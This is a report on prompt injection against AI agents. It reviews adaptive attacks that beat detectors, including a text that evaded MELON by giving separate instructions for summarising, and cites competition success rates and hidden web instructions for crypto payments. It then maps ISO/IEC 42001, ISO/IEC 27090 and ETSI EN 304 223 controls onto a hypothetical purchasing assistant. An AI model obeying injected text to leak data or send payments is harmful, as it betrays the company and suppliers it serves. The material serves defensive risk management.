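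Detectors also struggled because successful texts often read like routine company policy, such as a rule that staff must delete a temporary file after rescheduling a meeting. A detector strict enough to catch them would also block much genuine mail. Against MELON, the program found a text that gave one set of instructions for normal use and another for when the model was only summarising, as it was in MELON's second run, so that run produced no suspicious tool calls.

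Developers often train or tune a defence on the same kinds of attack that they later use to test it, so the test measures only how well the defence handles familiar attacks. Real attackers write their text after the defence exists. On AgentDojo, attacks against the MetaSecAlign defence succeeded 2% of the time before Nasr and colleagues wrote new ones for it, and 96% of the time afterwards.

More than 500 people also attacked some of the defences in an online competition. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the participants collectively succeeded in all of them. A defence that stops an automated attacker may therefore still fail against human attackers.

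These rates do not predict what would happen to a particular product. The attackers had a lot of computing power, and the program that attacked the detectors had access to their confidence scores, which someone sending an email would not have. The researchers also used different benchmarks for different defences, so the table cannot be used to rank them. Nasr and colleagues consider detectors useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks, but the results show that a near-zero score on a fixed list of attacks is not evidence that a defence is secure.

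### What NIST's proof establishes

The failure of twelve defences does not prove that every defence will fail. Apostol Vassilev, lead author on NIST's catalogue of attacks, makes a more general argument in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) that no finite set of guardrails can be enough. The argument is based on Gödel's incompleteness theorem, the 1931 result that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every true statement. The journal *IEEE Security & Privacy* published the paper in May 2026, and NIST announced it on 9 June.

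Vassilev starts with an ideal system that accepts prompts of any length and has unlimited computing power. A policy forbids some of the prompts. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts, because adding a harmless sentence to any of them produces a longer one that is also forbidden. A checker is a procedure that takes a statement and a proposed proof, and confirms the statement if the proof shows that it is true. The theorem is that for any checker, there is a true statement about the forbidden prompts that the checker will not confirm, whatever proof it is given.

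1. Choose a number n. For a forbidden prompt x, consider the statement "every program that outputs x is longer than n bits".
2. There are only finitely many programs of n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one forbidden prompt. Since there are infinitely many forbidden prompts, the statement is true for infinitely many of them.
3. Suppose the checker could confirm the statement for one of these prompts. A programmer could then write a program that goes through all prompts and proofs until the checker confirms one, and outputs that prompt.
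4. This program consists of a fixed part and the number n, which takes only about log₂ n bits to write down. If n is large enough, the whole program is shorter than n bits. It has therefore output a prompt that no program so short can output, which is a contradiction. The checker can never confirm the statement.

A second theorem covers real models, whose input has a maximum length. The number of possible prompts is then finite, so in principle someone could list every forbidden one. Vassilev points out that there are far too many to test, and assumes that there are far fewer guardrails than prompts they must handle.

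Vassilev concludes from these theorems that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy. In NIST's announcement he says there is "no finite set of guardrails that is universally robust against adversarial prompts". This conclusion goes further than the proof, because the statement that the checker cannot confirm is about the length of computer programs, and a guardrail can block a prompt without confirming that statement. For example, the theorem also applies to a system that accepts only a hundred prompts, all approved in advance, yet no forbidden prompt gets through that system.

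Such a system would be of little use to most people. Vassilev's other argument is that a useful assistant has to accept ordinary language, which is so ambiguous that attackers have practically unlimited ways to hide what they want. This is plausible, and the results of Nasr and colleagues support it, but it is about language and does not follow from Gödel. A later paper, *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026), presents an impossibility theorem about the opposite error, in which a set of rules for controlling agents fails to approve something safe.

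The paper is also mainly about jailbreaking, so it is less informative about indirect injection. A buyer and a competitor might ask for the timber prices in the same words, and a guardrail that checks only the words cannot distinguish between them, however many rules it has.

The practical advice does not depend on the disputed step. The proof includes no method for finding the prompts that work, so defenders can still make the search difficult. Vassilev recommends that organisations keep red teams looking for new attacks, update their guardrails as new attacks are found, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly. The aim is to make a new attack require more resources than attackers have.

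### The NCSC's argument from how models work

David C's article for the NCSC reaches a similar conclusion without mathematics. Parameterised queries could stop SQL injection because databases already treat commands and data differently, whereas language models do not. Detecting injections, training models to prioritise genuine instructions, and marking which text is data are all attempts to add a distinction that language models don't make. David C therefore thinks it very possible that developers will never mitigate prompt injection as completely as SQL injection.

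He therefore tells organisations to treat injection as a residual risk, one that remains after they have applied their controls, and to be wary of any product that claims to "stop" it. He fears that the history of SQL injection will repeat itself as companies add language models to most of their software. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, after many websites had come to depend on databases without protecting them, and safer defaults came only after a decade of breaches.

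This argument fits indirect injection better than Vassilev's does, because it concerns who an instruction comes from. It is also more cautious, because it applies to current language models and would be much weaker if someone designed a model that kept instructions and data apart internally. It gives no reason to expect any particular success rate for attacks, since a model without that separation built in could still learn to maintain it almost all the time.

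### The case for optimism

According to The Decoder, OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. About eight months later, the outlet asked whether Opus 5 had solved it for browsers. On the fixed collection, Anthropic cut the attack success rate for fifteen attempts by more than half between two successive models. If developers can keep reducing that rate, the theoretical possibility of an attack might matter as little as that of guessing a long password.

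The comparison with passwords is too generous at the moment, because attackers learn from each other's successes and can reuse a template across models, whereas guessing a password gets no easier with practice. Nasr and colleagues also showed that training a model on known attacks can leave it almost defenceless against new ones. The Shade and browser results are stronger evidence of progress than the fixed collection, since at least some of the attackers in those tests were targeting the specific model being tested.

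Another approach is to design the system so that certain attacks cannot work. In CaMeL, a design by researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, software outside the model controls which data may reach which tool. EconoTimes' *Multi-CaMeL Records 0% Attack Success in AI Agent Benchmark* (2026) reports that no attack succeeded when James Peters-Gill and colleagues tested a version for groups of agents on the MultiAgentDojo benchmark. On a separate benchmark, the agents' task completion rate was 3.2 percentage points lower than with safeguards applied to each agent individually.

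A design like this does not need to recognise an attack. If the furniture maker's software never lets price data into a message to an outside address, the competitor's email fails however it is worded. Vassilev counts rules on actions among his guardrails, but a rule this simple can hold without exception, much as the list of a hundred approved prompts does. The rule protects only the price data, though, and the same email might still persuade the assistant to tell the buyer, falsely, that a delivery was late. David C also recommends fixed safeguards of this sort, so his pessimism about the model is compatible with a reasonably secure system around it.

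### Why a low rate still matters

Suppose the purchasing assistant reads 4,000 emails, documents and web pages on each of 250 working days, or a million items a year. Most are harmless, and nobody knows what share of the rest contain injections aimed at agents, but it is not zero. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, July 2026) reported that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency payments.

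If each hostile item succeeds with probability p, and the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one of k hostile items succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. The table shows this chance for three assumptions about how many of the million items are hostile.

| Success rate per item | 10 hostile items a year | 100 a year | 1,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5% (Gemini 2.5 Pro in the competition) | 59% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
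| 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.5 in the competition) | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 0.2% (Claude Opus 5, replayed attacks) | 2% | 18% | 86% |
| 0.01% (hypothetical) | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

Even at a 0.2% success rate, a company that receives a thousand hostile items a year should expect about two successful attacks. The rate would have to fall by another factor of twenty to bring the chance of at least one successful attack a year down to 10%.

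However, the outcomes are not really independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates from an earlier Gray Swan benchmark of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred. The formula predicts 38% for ten and 99% for a hundred. Attacks apparently succeed easily in some situations and almost never in others, so the high percentages in the table probably overstate the risk for a typical company. The expected number of successes stays the same, so the successful attacks would be concentrated in companies with a vulnerable agent.

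An attacker can also test an attack before sending it. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed successful attacks on the models they had originally beaten, the attacks worked again at least half the time on the Claude and GPT models. The 0.5% success rate for Opus 4.5 comes from people who were still searching for an attack. Someone could search on their own account with the same model, then send the finished text to a thousand companies. It would be less reliable against agents with different instructions and tools, but the chance of success per email could still be far above 0.5%. David C advises companies to watch for failed tool calls, since an attacker will probably need several tries to get an attack right. If the attacker makes those tries elsewhere, the furniture maker's logs will contain only the final email.

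## What does ISO/IEC 42001 require of an organisation that runs agents?

As long as some injections succeed, a company that runs an agent has to decide how much of the remaining risk to accept. ISO/IEC 42001 leaves that decision to the company's management and requires a documented process for making it. The standard sets no maximum attack success rate. It applies to organisations that use AI systems as well as those that build them, so the furniture maker could seek certification for how it runs its purchasing assistant, even though another company developed the model.

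The full text is public in India's identical national edition, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2024). The standard does not mention prompt injection, tool calls or red-teaming, although ISO and IEC published it in December 2023, fifteen months after Willison proposed the name "prompt injection". Its examples of security threats specific to AI are data poisoning, model stealing (copying a model without permission) and model inversion (using a model's outputs to reconstruct its training data). The wording allows for other threats, but a company has to deal with injection only if its own risk assessment calls for it.

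The European edition has the same gap because CEN, a European standards organisation, approved the text of ISO/IEC (2023) without modification on 13 March 2026. CEN's members, which are national standards bodies, had until September to adopt it as a national standard. The deadline did not oblige any company to follow the standard.

### From scope to a risk entry

An organisation starts by setting the boundaries of its management system (clause 4.3). The furniture maker could include the purchasing assistant and leave out the chatbot on its website. Before it decides, it has to consider the requirements of interested parties, who include anyone its decisions could affect. If its contracts with suppliers forbid it to disclose their prices, it has a good reason to include an assistant that can look them up.

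Management then sets risk criteria, which separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones (6.1.1). The risk assessment itself (6.1.2) has four main steps:

1. Identify risks that help or hinder the organisation's objectives for AI.
2. Assess the consequences for the organisation, for individuals and for societies.
3. Estimate a realistic likelihood for each risk, where this is applicable.
4. Work out the level of each risk, compare it with the criteria, and decide which risks to treat first.

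The process must also be able to produce "consistent, valid and comparable results" when someone repeats it.

An organisation writes its own objectives, so it could overlook injection when it sets them. Suppose the furniture maker's only objective is that the assistant answers buyers' questions correctly. The attack described earlier did not hinder that objective, since the buyer got a correct answer while the price list went to a competitor. An auditor could still object, because the company also has to plan how to prevent or reduce undesired effects, and an assessment that ignores a well-known attack is hard to defend as valid. The auditor's case would be much easier if the company had adopted an objective such as keeping suppliers' terms confidential.

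Clause 6.1.4 adds an impact assessment, which covers both intended use and foreseeable misuse and considers people inside and outside the organisation. The company has to consider the results in its risk assessment. For the purchasing assistant, the people affected might include the suppliers' sales staff, whose names and phone numbers appear throughout the mailbox. The guidance in Annex B suggests reassessing when the level of automation or the sensitivity of the data changes significantly, which would probably include letting the assistant pay invoices.

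The furniture maker's risk entry might look like this:

| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Risk | Text from an outsider leads the assistant to send prices or contract terms to an unauthorised address |
| Possible sources | Emails, attachments, web pages and descriptions of tools from other companies |
| Consequences | The company loses bargaining power, suppliers' competitors learn their prices, and personal contact details leak |
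| Likelihood | 18% a year, assuming 100 hostile items that each succeed 0.2% of the time |
| Risk criterion | No more than 1% a year for the loss of the price list |
| Decision | Unacceptable, so treat it before the assistant goes into use |

ISO/IEC 42001 does not require this layout or percentages, and many companies would write "high" or "medium" instead. The 18% is less precise than it looks, because the number of hostile items is a guess and the success rate comes from replayed attacks. An auditor can reasonably ask where both numbers came from.

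The same register should also include risks that involve no attacker, such as the assistant logging in to a supplier's system with a password it found in an old email. The standard defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty", which covers both accidents and attacks.

### Choosing controls and justifying the choice

The next step is risk treatment (6.1.3). ISO/IEC 42001 does not list the possible treatments, but NIST names four in a document that maps its AI risk framework to the final draft of the standard: mitigating, transferring, avoiding or accepting the risk. The furniture maker could avoid the risk by removing the assistant's ability to send mail, but buyers use it every hour, so the company decides to mitigate the risk.

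The organisation now has to determine which controls it needs and compare them with the 38 reference controls in Annex A, to check that it has not left out anything necessary. It also has to consider whether it needs controls that are not in the annex. The annex's opening paragraph allows organisations to leave out reference controls and design their own, even though each reference control contains the word "shall".

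The company records the outcome in a statement of applicability, which lists the necessary controls and explains why controls were included or excluded. The furniture maker could exclude control A.7.2, on managing data for the development of AI systems, because it bought a finished model and doesn't train any. It would struggle to justify excluding event logs for an assistant that sends mail in the company's name.

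Designated managers must approve the treatment plan and accept the residual risk. This fits David C's advice to treat injection as a residual risk. A manager at the furniture maker would have to approve a document describing how the assistant might still leak prices.

### The reference controls that matter for agents

Control A.6.2.2 requires an organisation to document requirements for new AI systems and for "material enhancements" to existing ones. A new tool is arguably a material enhancement, since an assistant that can send mail poses a different risk from one that can only read it. The text leaves this unclear, so the term is worth defining in the organisation's own procedures.

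A.6.2.4 covers verification and validation, meaning checks that a system meets its specification and suits its purpose. The organisation defines the checks and the criteria for using them. Annex B suggests considering test methods, acceptable error rates and the behaviour of both the whole system and its parts, but it does not mention attackers. Its closest reference is in the guidance on monitoring, which notes that some assessments can require the "controlled introduction of erroneous or spurious data". A company can reasonably treat injection tests as part of A.6.2.4, but it could also test only the accuracy of the answers and still claim to have applied the control.

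Under A.6.2.5, the organisation writes a deployment plan and makes sure that the system meets the appropriate requirements before release. A requirement that the test environment be isolated might have prevented the Anthropic incidents, provided someone confirmed the isolation by trying to open an outside connection, not just by reading the configuration document.

**Monitoring and logs.** A.6.2.6 requires the organisation to define how it will monitor, repair, update and support a system in use. The guidance on this control recommends identifying security threats specific to AI. A.6.2.8 requires event logs at least while the system is in use. Annex B suggests recording the time of each use, the data the system worked on and any outputs outside the system's intended range.

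The data the model read is especially important when someone investigates an injection, because a log of tool calls alone would not show why the purchasing assistant had emailed the prices. The furniture maker therefore has to log that data as well as the model's actions, and protect the log because it will contain confidential mail.

**Data quality and provenance.** A.7.4 applies to data used to develop and operate an AI system, and A.7.5 requires a process for recording where the system's data came from. Annex B lists production data, the data a system processes in normal use, as a category. On that reading, both controls cover the emails the assistant retrieves. Most of the guidance concerns older problems, such as biased or badly labelled training data. An accurate record that a message came from an unknown sender would not stop the model from following instructions in it. None of the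 A.7 controls addresses which sources may give an agent instructions.

The control "Tooling resources" (A.4.4) is less relevant to agents than its name suggests. It requires documentation of the tools behind an AI system, and the examples in Annex B are mostly algorithms, evaluation methods and software for building models. A company could include the assistant's mail and records tools in this documentation, and that inventory would be useful, but the control does not limit what the tools may do.

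A.8.4 requires a plan for telling users about incidents. The assistant's users are the buyers, but a leak of timber prices would mainly hurt the furniture maker and its suppliers. The furniture maker would therefore also need A.8.5, under which it determines what it must report to other interested parties. A.8.3 gives outsiders a way to report harm, which a supplier could use if it received a strange message from the assistant.

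A.9.4 requires the organisation to use a system as intended and in line with its documentation. If the documentation describes the assistant only as something that "helps with purchasing", the organisation has little basis for deciding whether the assistant may log in to a supplier's system. The guidance on A.9.3, which covers objectives for responsible use, suggests having human reviewers who can override the system's decisions. A company could extend this by requiring approval for certain tool calls.

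**Suppliers.** Control A.10.3 requires the organisation to have a process for making sure that the model, tools and other AI system components its suppliers provide fit its own approach to responsible AI. Annex B recommends adjusting the amount of ongoing monitoring to the risk. For example, a currency converter is a good candidate for frequent checks if its maker can rewrite its description after approval. A.10.2 requires the parties to divide responsibilities so that, for instance, the furniture maker does not assume that the model's developer is watching for suspicious emails.

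A company that relied on NIST's mapping could easily miss the most useful of these controls. For the part of its framework on evaluating security and resilience, NIST lists seven matching controls, including roles, policies and design documentation. The seven don't include verification and validation, monitoring, or event logs, all of which NIST lists under evaluating safety.

### The evidence an auditor would ask for

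The table shows how the furniture maker might treat the risk of leaked prices. The two measures that most directly prevent a leak are the company's own additions, because Annex A contains nothing so specific.

| Measure | Basis in the standard | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Once the assistant has opened the price records, software blocks its mail to any address that is not on an approved list | Additional control under 6.1.3 | The rule's settings and a log of blocked test messages |
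| A buyer approves every message to a new address | Additional control, drawing on the guidance for A.9.3 | Approval records, including refusals, and interviews with buyers |
| Testers try to inject instructions before release and after each change of model or tool | A.6.2.4 and A.6.2.5 | The attacks used, the results, and pass criteria dated before the test |
| Software logs each tool call together with the text the model had read | A.6.2.8 | The complete record of a session that the auditor picks |
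| Suppliers of the model and tools announce changes in advance | A.10.3 | Contracts, notices, and a comparison of approved and current tool descriptions |
| Staff know whom to inform after a leak | A.8.4 and A.8.5 | The plan and the record of a practice run |

Some of this evidence is much stronger than the rest. A policy that requires buyers to approve messages shows what the company intended. If the records show that buyers approved 5,000 messages in a row, most within two seconds, the auditor has reason to doubt that anyone was reading them.

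Several ways to steal the prices remain. An attacker could take over the mailbox of a supplier on the approved list, or a hurried buyer could approve the wrong message. Old emails may also quote prices, which the blocking rule would miss because it is triggered only when the assistant opens the price records. The company estimates the likelihood again with these routes in mind. If it believes the risk is now below 1% a year, management can accept it. This figure is also a judgement, since no practical test could measure such a small risk accurately.

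In its published advice, Schellman, which carries out ISO/IEC 42001 audits, expects organisations to assess the likelihood and impact of risks and compare the results with their risk criteria. According to Cloud Security Alliance's *ISO 42001 requirements explained*, auditors verify that an organisation has adopted the necessary controls, justified the ones it left out and documented any it added.

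SIS Certifications' *Documentation required for ISO/IEC 42001:2023 certifications* (2024) lists more than forty kinds of document, from the statement of applicability to the minutes of management meetings. Security tests have no separate entry and would come under the final item, which covers any records that Annex A makes relevant. SIS Certifications warns that the list is one person's understanding of the standard, not an exact interpretation. Still, a company that used this list to prepare for its audit could produce many documents without ever testing its own agent by attacking it.

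### Running, checking and correcting

Once the assistant is in use, clause 8 requires the company to operate its controls, monitor whether they work and verify that the treatment plan is effective. The company must also repeat the risk assessment at planned intervals and whenever significant changes are proposed or occur. Most people would consider replacing the model a significant change. A newly published attack is a less clear case, because it can increase the risk without any change to the company's system. A company that reassesses every December could argue that it conforms even if it ignores an attack published in January. It can prevent this gap by writing a procedure that requires a reassessment when a new attack is published.

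Clause 9 requires internal audits, with auditors chosen to keep the process objective and impartial. Top management must also review the whole management system at planned intervals, considering audit results, monitoring results and changes outside the company. For the purchasing assistant, a useful report to management might include the number of blocked messages, the results of the latest injection tests and any new tools staff have requested.

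A company can suffer a successful attack without breaching the standard. Clause 10.2 applies to a nonconformity, which is a failure to fulfil a requirement, for example if testers skipped the injection tests in the treatment plan. If the company did everything it had planned and the attacker used a route that management had knowingly accepted, the company may have conformed throughout. It would still have to consider corrective action under clause 8.1, because a control had failed to achieve its intended result.

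After a nonconformity, the organisation deals with the consequences, looks for the causes, checks whether similar problems exist elsewhere, takes any action needed and reviews whether the action worked. Such a review would have helped Cline, which deleted the wrong credential. Testing the exposed credential after the clean-up would have shown that it still worked.

### Two companion standards on security

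ISO/IEC 27001 is the equivalent management standard for information security, which ISO and IEC define as protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. It has the same clause structure as ISO/IEC 42001, so a company can run both systems with a single internal audit programme and management review. Annex D of ISO/IEC 42001 recommends this combination to organisations that want to address security as thoroughly as AI. It also notes that an AI system contains a lot of ordinary technology. The furniture maker's mail server and records system need protection whether or not an agent uses them, and ISO/IEC 27001 has reference controls for this, including controls on access rights, logging and data leakage.

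Neither standard replaces the other. An auditor who checked access rights under ISO/IEC 27001 might find nothing wrong with the purchasing assistant, because its account has every permission it uses. A risk assessment that considers the model's behaviour could reveal the confused deputy problem, and data leakage controls could then help address it.

ISO/IEC 27090 provides the detail on attacks that ISO/IEC 42001 lacks. ISO/IEC (2026) published it on 14 October 2026 to help organisations that develop or use AI systems understand, detect and mitigate threats specific to AI. ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090*, a guide on an independent website, reports that the standard covers at least a dozen threats, including prompt injection, with about a page on each. Each page describes the threat, its possible consequences, and ways to detect and mitigate it. One annex maps the attacks to stages of a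 system's life and to the assets they affect.

The document only gives guidance, so companies cannot be certified against it as they can against ISO/IEC 42001. A company can use the document's list of threats to check its risk register, and an auditor may now ask why the register omits a threat that appears in an ISO standard. ISO27001security criticises the standard for largely disregarding accidents, design flaws and insiders. The standard would help the furniture maker with the competitor's email but probably not with an assistant that misunderstands a buyer's request.

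### Rules for the certifiers

ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for bodies that audit and certify AI management systems. It supplements ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. ISO (2025) says the new standard is meant to ensure that certifiers have the necessary competence and rigour. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025), from the British national standards body, explains that specific competence criteria are needed because this is a new certification market. In the furniture maker's case, an auditor who did not know that a model reads emails and instructions as a single text might accept a log that leaves out the emails.

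The final draft from ISO/IEC (2025) has clauses on the scope of certification, choosing the audit team, remote audits and how long an audit should take. According to iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006:2025*, the published version also covers suspending and withdrawing certificates, and includes worked examples for calculating audit time and a certificate template. Accreditation bodies can use the standard as their criterion for assessing certifiers.

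These rules should make audits more consistent, but an audit is still not a security test of the client's agent. A certificate issued in 2024 may still be valid even though the first audit took place before ISO/IEC 42006 was published. A customer could ask the certifier whether it has since been accredited under the new standard.

### What does a certificate prove?

The main criticism of ISO/IEC 42001 is that a certificate confirms that an organisation follows a process, not that its defences work. This is not in dispute, since ISO describes the standard as "risk-based" and "process-oriented". The important question is how much an assessor can learn about the defences from the process.

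An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is little help in comparing the safety of two companies' agents, because each company sets its own risk criteria. The furniture maker might accept a 1% chance a year of losing its price list, while a rival accepts 20%. Both could be certified for the same kind of assistant, and a customer who sees only the certificates could not tell which company has the stricter limit.

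Test results can mislead even a careful auditor. Suppose the furniture maker decides that fewer than 1% of attacks may succeed, replays a public collection of old attacks and finds that 0.2% succeed. It has defined a measure, set a criterion and met it. But Nasr and colleagues showed that such a result is weak evidence of protection against an attacker who adapts. An auditor who knew this would ask whether the testers had adapted their attacks, but the wording of A.6.2.4 does not require the company to adapt them.

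Auditors look at more than paperwork, contrary to what the criticism might imply. The standard requires evidence that controls are effective, and its definition of a control includes a note that controls "may not always exert the intended or assumed modifying effect". It defines effectiveness as the extent to which an organisation carries out its plans and achieves the planned results. If the furniture maker plans that no price list will reach an unapproved address, an auditor can ask for proof that the block works, but if it plans only that all buyers will complete a training course, attendance records may be enough. A company that writes demanding, testable objectives therefore gets a more meaningful certificate.

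No certificate can reasonably be expected to guarantee that prompt injection will fail, since evidence indicates that the risk cannot yet be eliminated. AIUC-1, a newer scheme designed for agents, bases certification on technical tests, which would provide more information than ISO/IEC 42001 certification about the agent on the day of the test. Test results can become outdated when the developer changes the model or someone invents a better attack, but a management system should include a procedure for noticing such changes and testing again.

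Simply comparing incident counts at certified and uncertified organisations would not show whether certification reduces incidents. Careful companies may be more likely to seek certification, which would make the standard look more effective than it is. Certification may also lead a company to keep better logs and discover attacks that others miss, which would have the opposite effect. A fair study would need to compare similar companies before and after certification and count incidents in the same way. The same is true of ISO/IEC 27001, and evidence that it reduces incidents would be only indirect evidence about agents, because many ordinary security incidents involve stolen passwords or unpatched software, while the purchasing assistant can leak prices without either.

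Defenders of a risk-based standard can reply that it lasts longer than any list of attacks. The three examples of AI threats in ISO/IEC 42001 already looked incomplete in 2023, but its requirement to assess risks applied to prompt injection without an amendment. Lists also take a long time to agree on. ISO27001security's *AI security standard 27090* notes that work on that standard began in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared, and that publication took until October 2026. Agents that run commands and send mail became common in the meantime.

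However, a process lasts only because it leaves out specific knowledge that people must then supply. If nobody at the furniture maker has heard of indirect injection, a well-run risk assessment can miss it every year, and an equally uninformed auditor will not notice. ISO/IEC 42001 does require competent staff, but the organisation decides what competence it needs. The standard also uses a list as a check, requiring companies to compare their chosen controls with Annex A in case they have forgotten one, but this cannot reveal a missing defence against injection because the annex has no control written for it. The furniture maker would have a better chance of finding the gap if it also checked its register against ISO/IEC 27090 and the technical requirements in ETSI EN 304 223.

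## What do security standards require at each stage of a system's life?

The 13 principles of EN 304 223, which ETSI adopted in December 2025, cover five phases of an AI system's life: secure design, development, deployment, maintenance and end of life. The text mentions indirect prompt injection only once, in the introduction, and no provision mentions agents or tool calls. The furniture maker has to work out for itself which general requirements apply to an assistant that a stranger's email can mislead.

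### Who has to act

ETSI published an earlier version of its standard in April 2025 as a technical specification, TS 104 223. The standard gives most of the duties to three groups. Developers create or adapt a model or system, system operators deploy it in their own infrastructure or maintain it, and data custodians control its data permissions and protect the data's integrity. One organisation can belong to several groups. The furniture maker is a system operator because it runs the assistant, and a data custodian because it decides who may see its price records.

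The furniture maker may be a developer as well as an operator. It didn't build the model, but it wrote the system prompt and connected the model to the mail and records systems, and "adapting" an AI system could easily include that work. The provisions on logging prompt changes and retesting after updates address only developers. If the company considered itself only an operator, it could leave both tasks to the model's maker, who would not be watching for changes to the furniture maker's prompt.

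The standard also defines end-users, who here are the buyers, and "affected entities", who are outsiders. Its definition of affected entities covers individuals and technologies that AI systems do not directly affect, which may be a drafting error. If it means people affected indirectly, it includes the suppliers whose prices could leak. The standard makes only one recommendation about affected entities, that developers and operators should support them during and after an incident.

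These provisions matter most for an agent, in the order in which they appear:

| Provision | Addressed to | Wording | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1.2-2 | Developers, operators | Shall | Design and build the system to withstand adversarial attacks, unexpected inputs and failures |
| 5.1.2-6 | Developers, operators | Shall | Grant only the permissions on other systems that the AI system needs, and assess their risks |
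| 5.1.3-1 | Developers, operators | Shall (the list of attacks: should) | Analyse threats and manage security risks |
| 5.1.3-2 | Developers, operators | Shall (the detail: should) | Pass on threats that developers cannot resolve |
| 5.1.4-3 | Developers, operators | Shall | Support human oversight with technical measures, where oversight is a risk control |
| 5.2.1-4.1 | Developers, operators, data custodians | Shall | Check and sanitise data and inputs |
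| 5.2.4-3 | Developers | Should | Keep a log of changes to system prompts |
| 5.4.1-2 | Developers | Should | Treat a major update as a new version and test it again |
| 5.4.2-1 | Operators | Shall | Log system and user actions |
| 5.4.2-2 | Operators | Should | Analyse the logs |

### Design

The requirement to withstand adversarial attacks covers prompt injection without using the term. ETSI defines an adversarial attack as an attempt to manipulate a model with "specially crafted inputs" so that it produces errors or unintended outcomes, and the competitor's email fits this definition. The same provision covers unexpected inputs, so it also applies when there is no attacker, such as when the assistant treats a supplier's good-faith request to cancel an order as an instruction to itself. NIST's catalogue of attacks doesn't include such cases.

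The provision requires a system to withstand attacks, but the standard sets no limit on how many attacks may succeed or how much damage they may cause, so two assessors could reach opposite conclusions about the same assistant. The drafters cannot have meant perfect resistance, because a later provision states that "a higher level of risk will remain" in AI systems despite the controls. Requiring perfect resistance would also rule out every current agent, since attackers beat all 13 models in the Gray Swan competition. It seems more reasonable to apply the requirement to the whole system, including the software that limits what a misled model can do.

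**Permissions.** The purchasing assistant would pass the first half of provision 5.1.2-6 because it needs to read the suppliers' mailbox, look up prices and write to outside addresses. The competitor's attack used only those three permissions. The provision's second half requires a risk assessment of the permissions. A review that assessed each one separately might well approve them all, so the company should also consider what an attacker could do with all three together.

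**Threat analysis.** Provision 5.1.3-1 requires developers and operators to analyse threats, and recommends that threat modelling address attacks "such as data poisoning, model inversion, and membership inference". All three examples concern training data; membership inference, for instance, means working out whether a particular record was in it. The furniture maker did no training, and its threat model could cover all three attacks without addressing the text its assistant reads every morning.

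The words "such as" show that the list isn't exhaustive, though, and the duty to analyse threats doesn't depend on the list. An assessor could therefore reasonably fail an agent's threat analysis for omitting prompt injection. The principle also cites a 2023 edition of NIST's catalogue and other lists of attacks, but only as background reading.

Provision 5.1.3-1.1 is clearer than ISO/IEC 42001 about which changes require a new look at risk. Under the provision, threat modelling and risk management must address any risk that arises from a new or updated setting or configuration option, at any stage of the system's life. The ISO standard requires a new risk assessment after "significant" changes, but people can disagree about which changes are significant. If the furniture maker switches on a tool that changes suppliers' bank details, the provision requires it to consider the security risks,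 however small the change seems to the person making it.

Another sub-provision requires developers to manage the risks of functions that a system doesn't need. ETSI's example is a model that handles several types of input in a system that uses only one. If the purchasing assistant doesn't need images, the company could stop it from opening them, so it wouldn't read any instructions an attacker had hidden there.

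Developers have to tell operators about AI security threats that they cannot resolve, and operators have to tell end-users. Prompt injection is a clear example of such a threat. System cards for new models already provide some of this information. The furniture maker would have to explain to its buyers that a message in the mailbox can redirect the assistant. It would help to add that the assistant may have taken other actions even when its answer is correct.

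The standard recommends, but does not require, that the warning describe the risk, its potential impact and what to do about it, so a vendor that wrote one sentence in the terms of service could argue that it had communicated the threat. Even a good warning has limited value in this case, because the buyer who asked about timber deliveries never saw the outgoing email.

**Human oversight.** ETSI recommends that designers make human oversight possible. Under the stricter provision 5.1.4-3, an organisation that counts oversight as a risk control must design, verify and maintain technical measures that reduce the risk through that oversight. If the furniture maker relies on buyers to approve messages to new addresses, it therefore needs an approval screen that shows the recipient and the full text. The dialog in Invariant Labs' experiment with Cursor would be hard to defend under this provision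 because it hid the field containing the stolen data. Since the provision requires verification, an assessor also has reason to ask whether anyone has checked that approvers notice bad messages, which the company could do by planting a few.

### Development

Provision 5.2.1-4.1 is the closest the standard comes to requiring an injection filter, but its wording is ambiguous. Developers, operators and data custodians have to apply "checks and sanitisation to data and inputs when designing the model", and repeat this when they revise the model in response to user feedback or continuous learning. Read narrowly, this covers only the material used to build a model, so the furniture maker has nothing to do. Read broadly, it also covers every email the assistant opens. The phrase "when designing the model" supports the narrow reading, while the definitions support the broad one, since sanitisation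 includes removing malicious content and input data means whatever a system calculates its output from.

A company that accepts the wider reading could comply by installing a detector, which would be a weak defence on its own against attackers who adapt.

Several other development provisions would have helped in the Cline case. ETSI requires an inventory of assets that includes their connections. In Cline's project, the agent that sorted bug reports shared a cache with the job that published releases, and an accurate inventory would have shown the link. The standard also requires a clear and accessible policy for reporting vulnerabilities, but does not specify how quickly to respond. Cline did not act on Adnan Khan's report for more than five weeks.

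Operators must tailor their disaster recovery plans to attacks on AI systems, and they should be able to restore a known good state. For an agent with lasting memory, that would include a copy of the memory from before the attack, because reinstalling the software would not remove an instruction planted in memory by the attack.

Under provision 5.2.4-3, developers "should" keep a log of system-prompt changes, which suggests that they may leave it out. That is harder to defend given an earlier provision, 5.1.2-3, which requires an audit trail covering the operation and lifecycle management of the system's prompts. A record of changes is an obvious part of managing a prompt. After a leak, investigators would want to know which standing instructions the assistant had that day, and whether somebody had recently deleted the line about keeping prices confidential. Keeping the log takes very little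 effort, so developers have little reason to omit it.

### Deployment, maintenance and disposal

The requirements for the deployment phase mostly concern communication. Operators must tell end-users how to use the system appropriately, what its limitations are and how it might fail. Testing before deployment is also compulsory, but the provisions on it raise questions about evidence that are better discussed with red-teaming.

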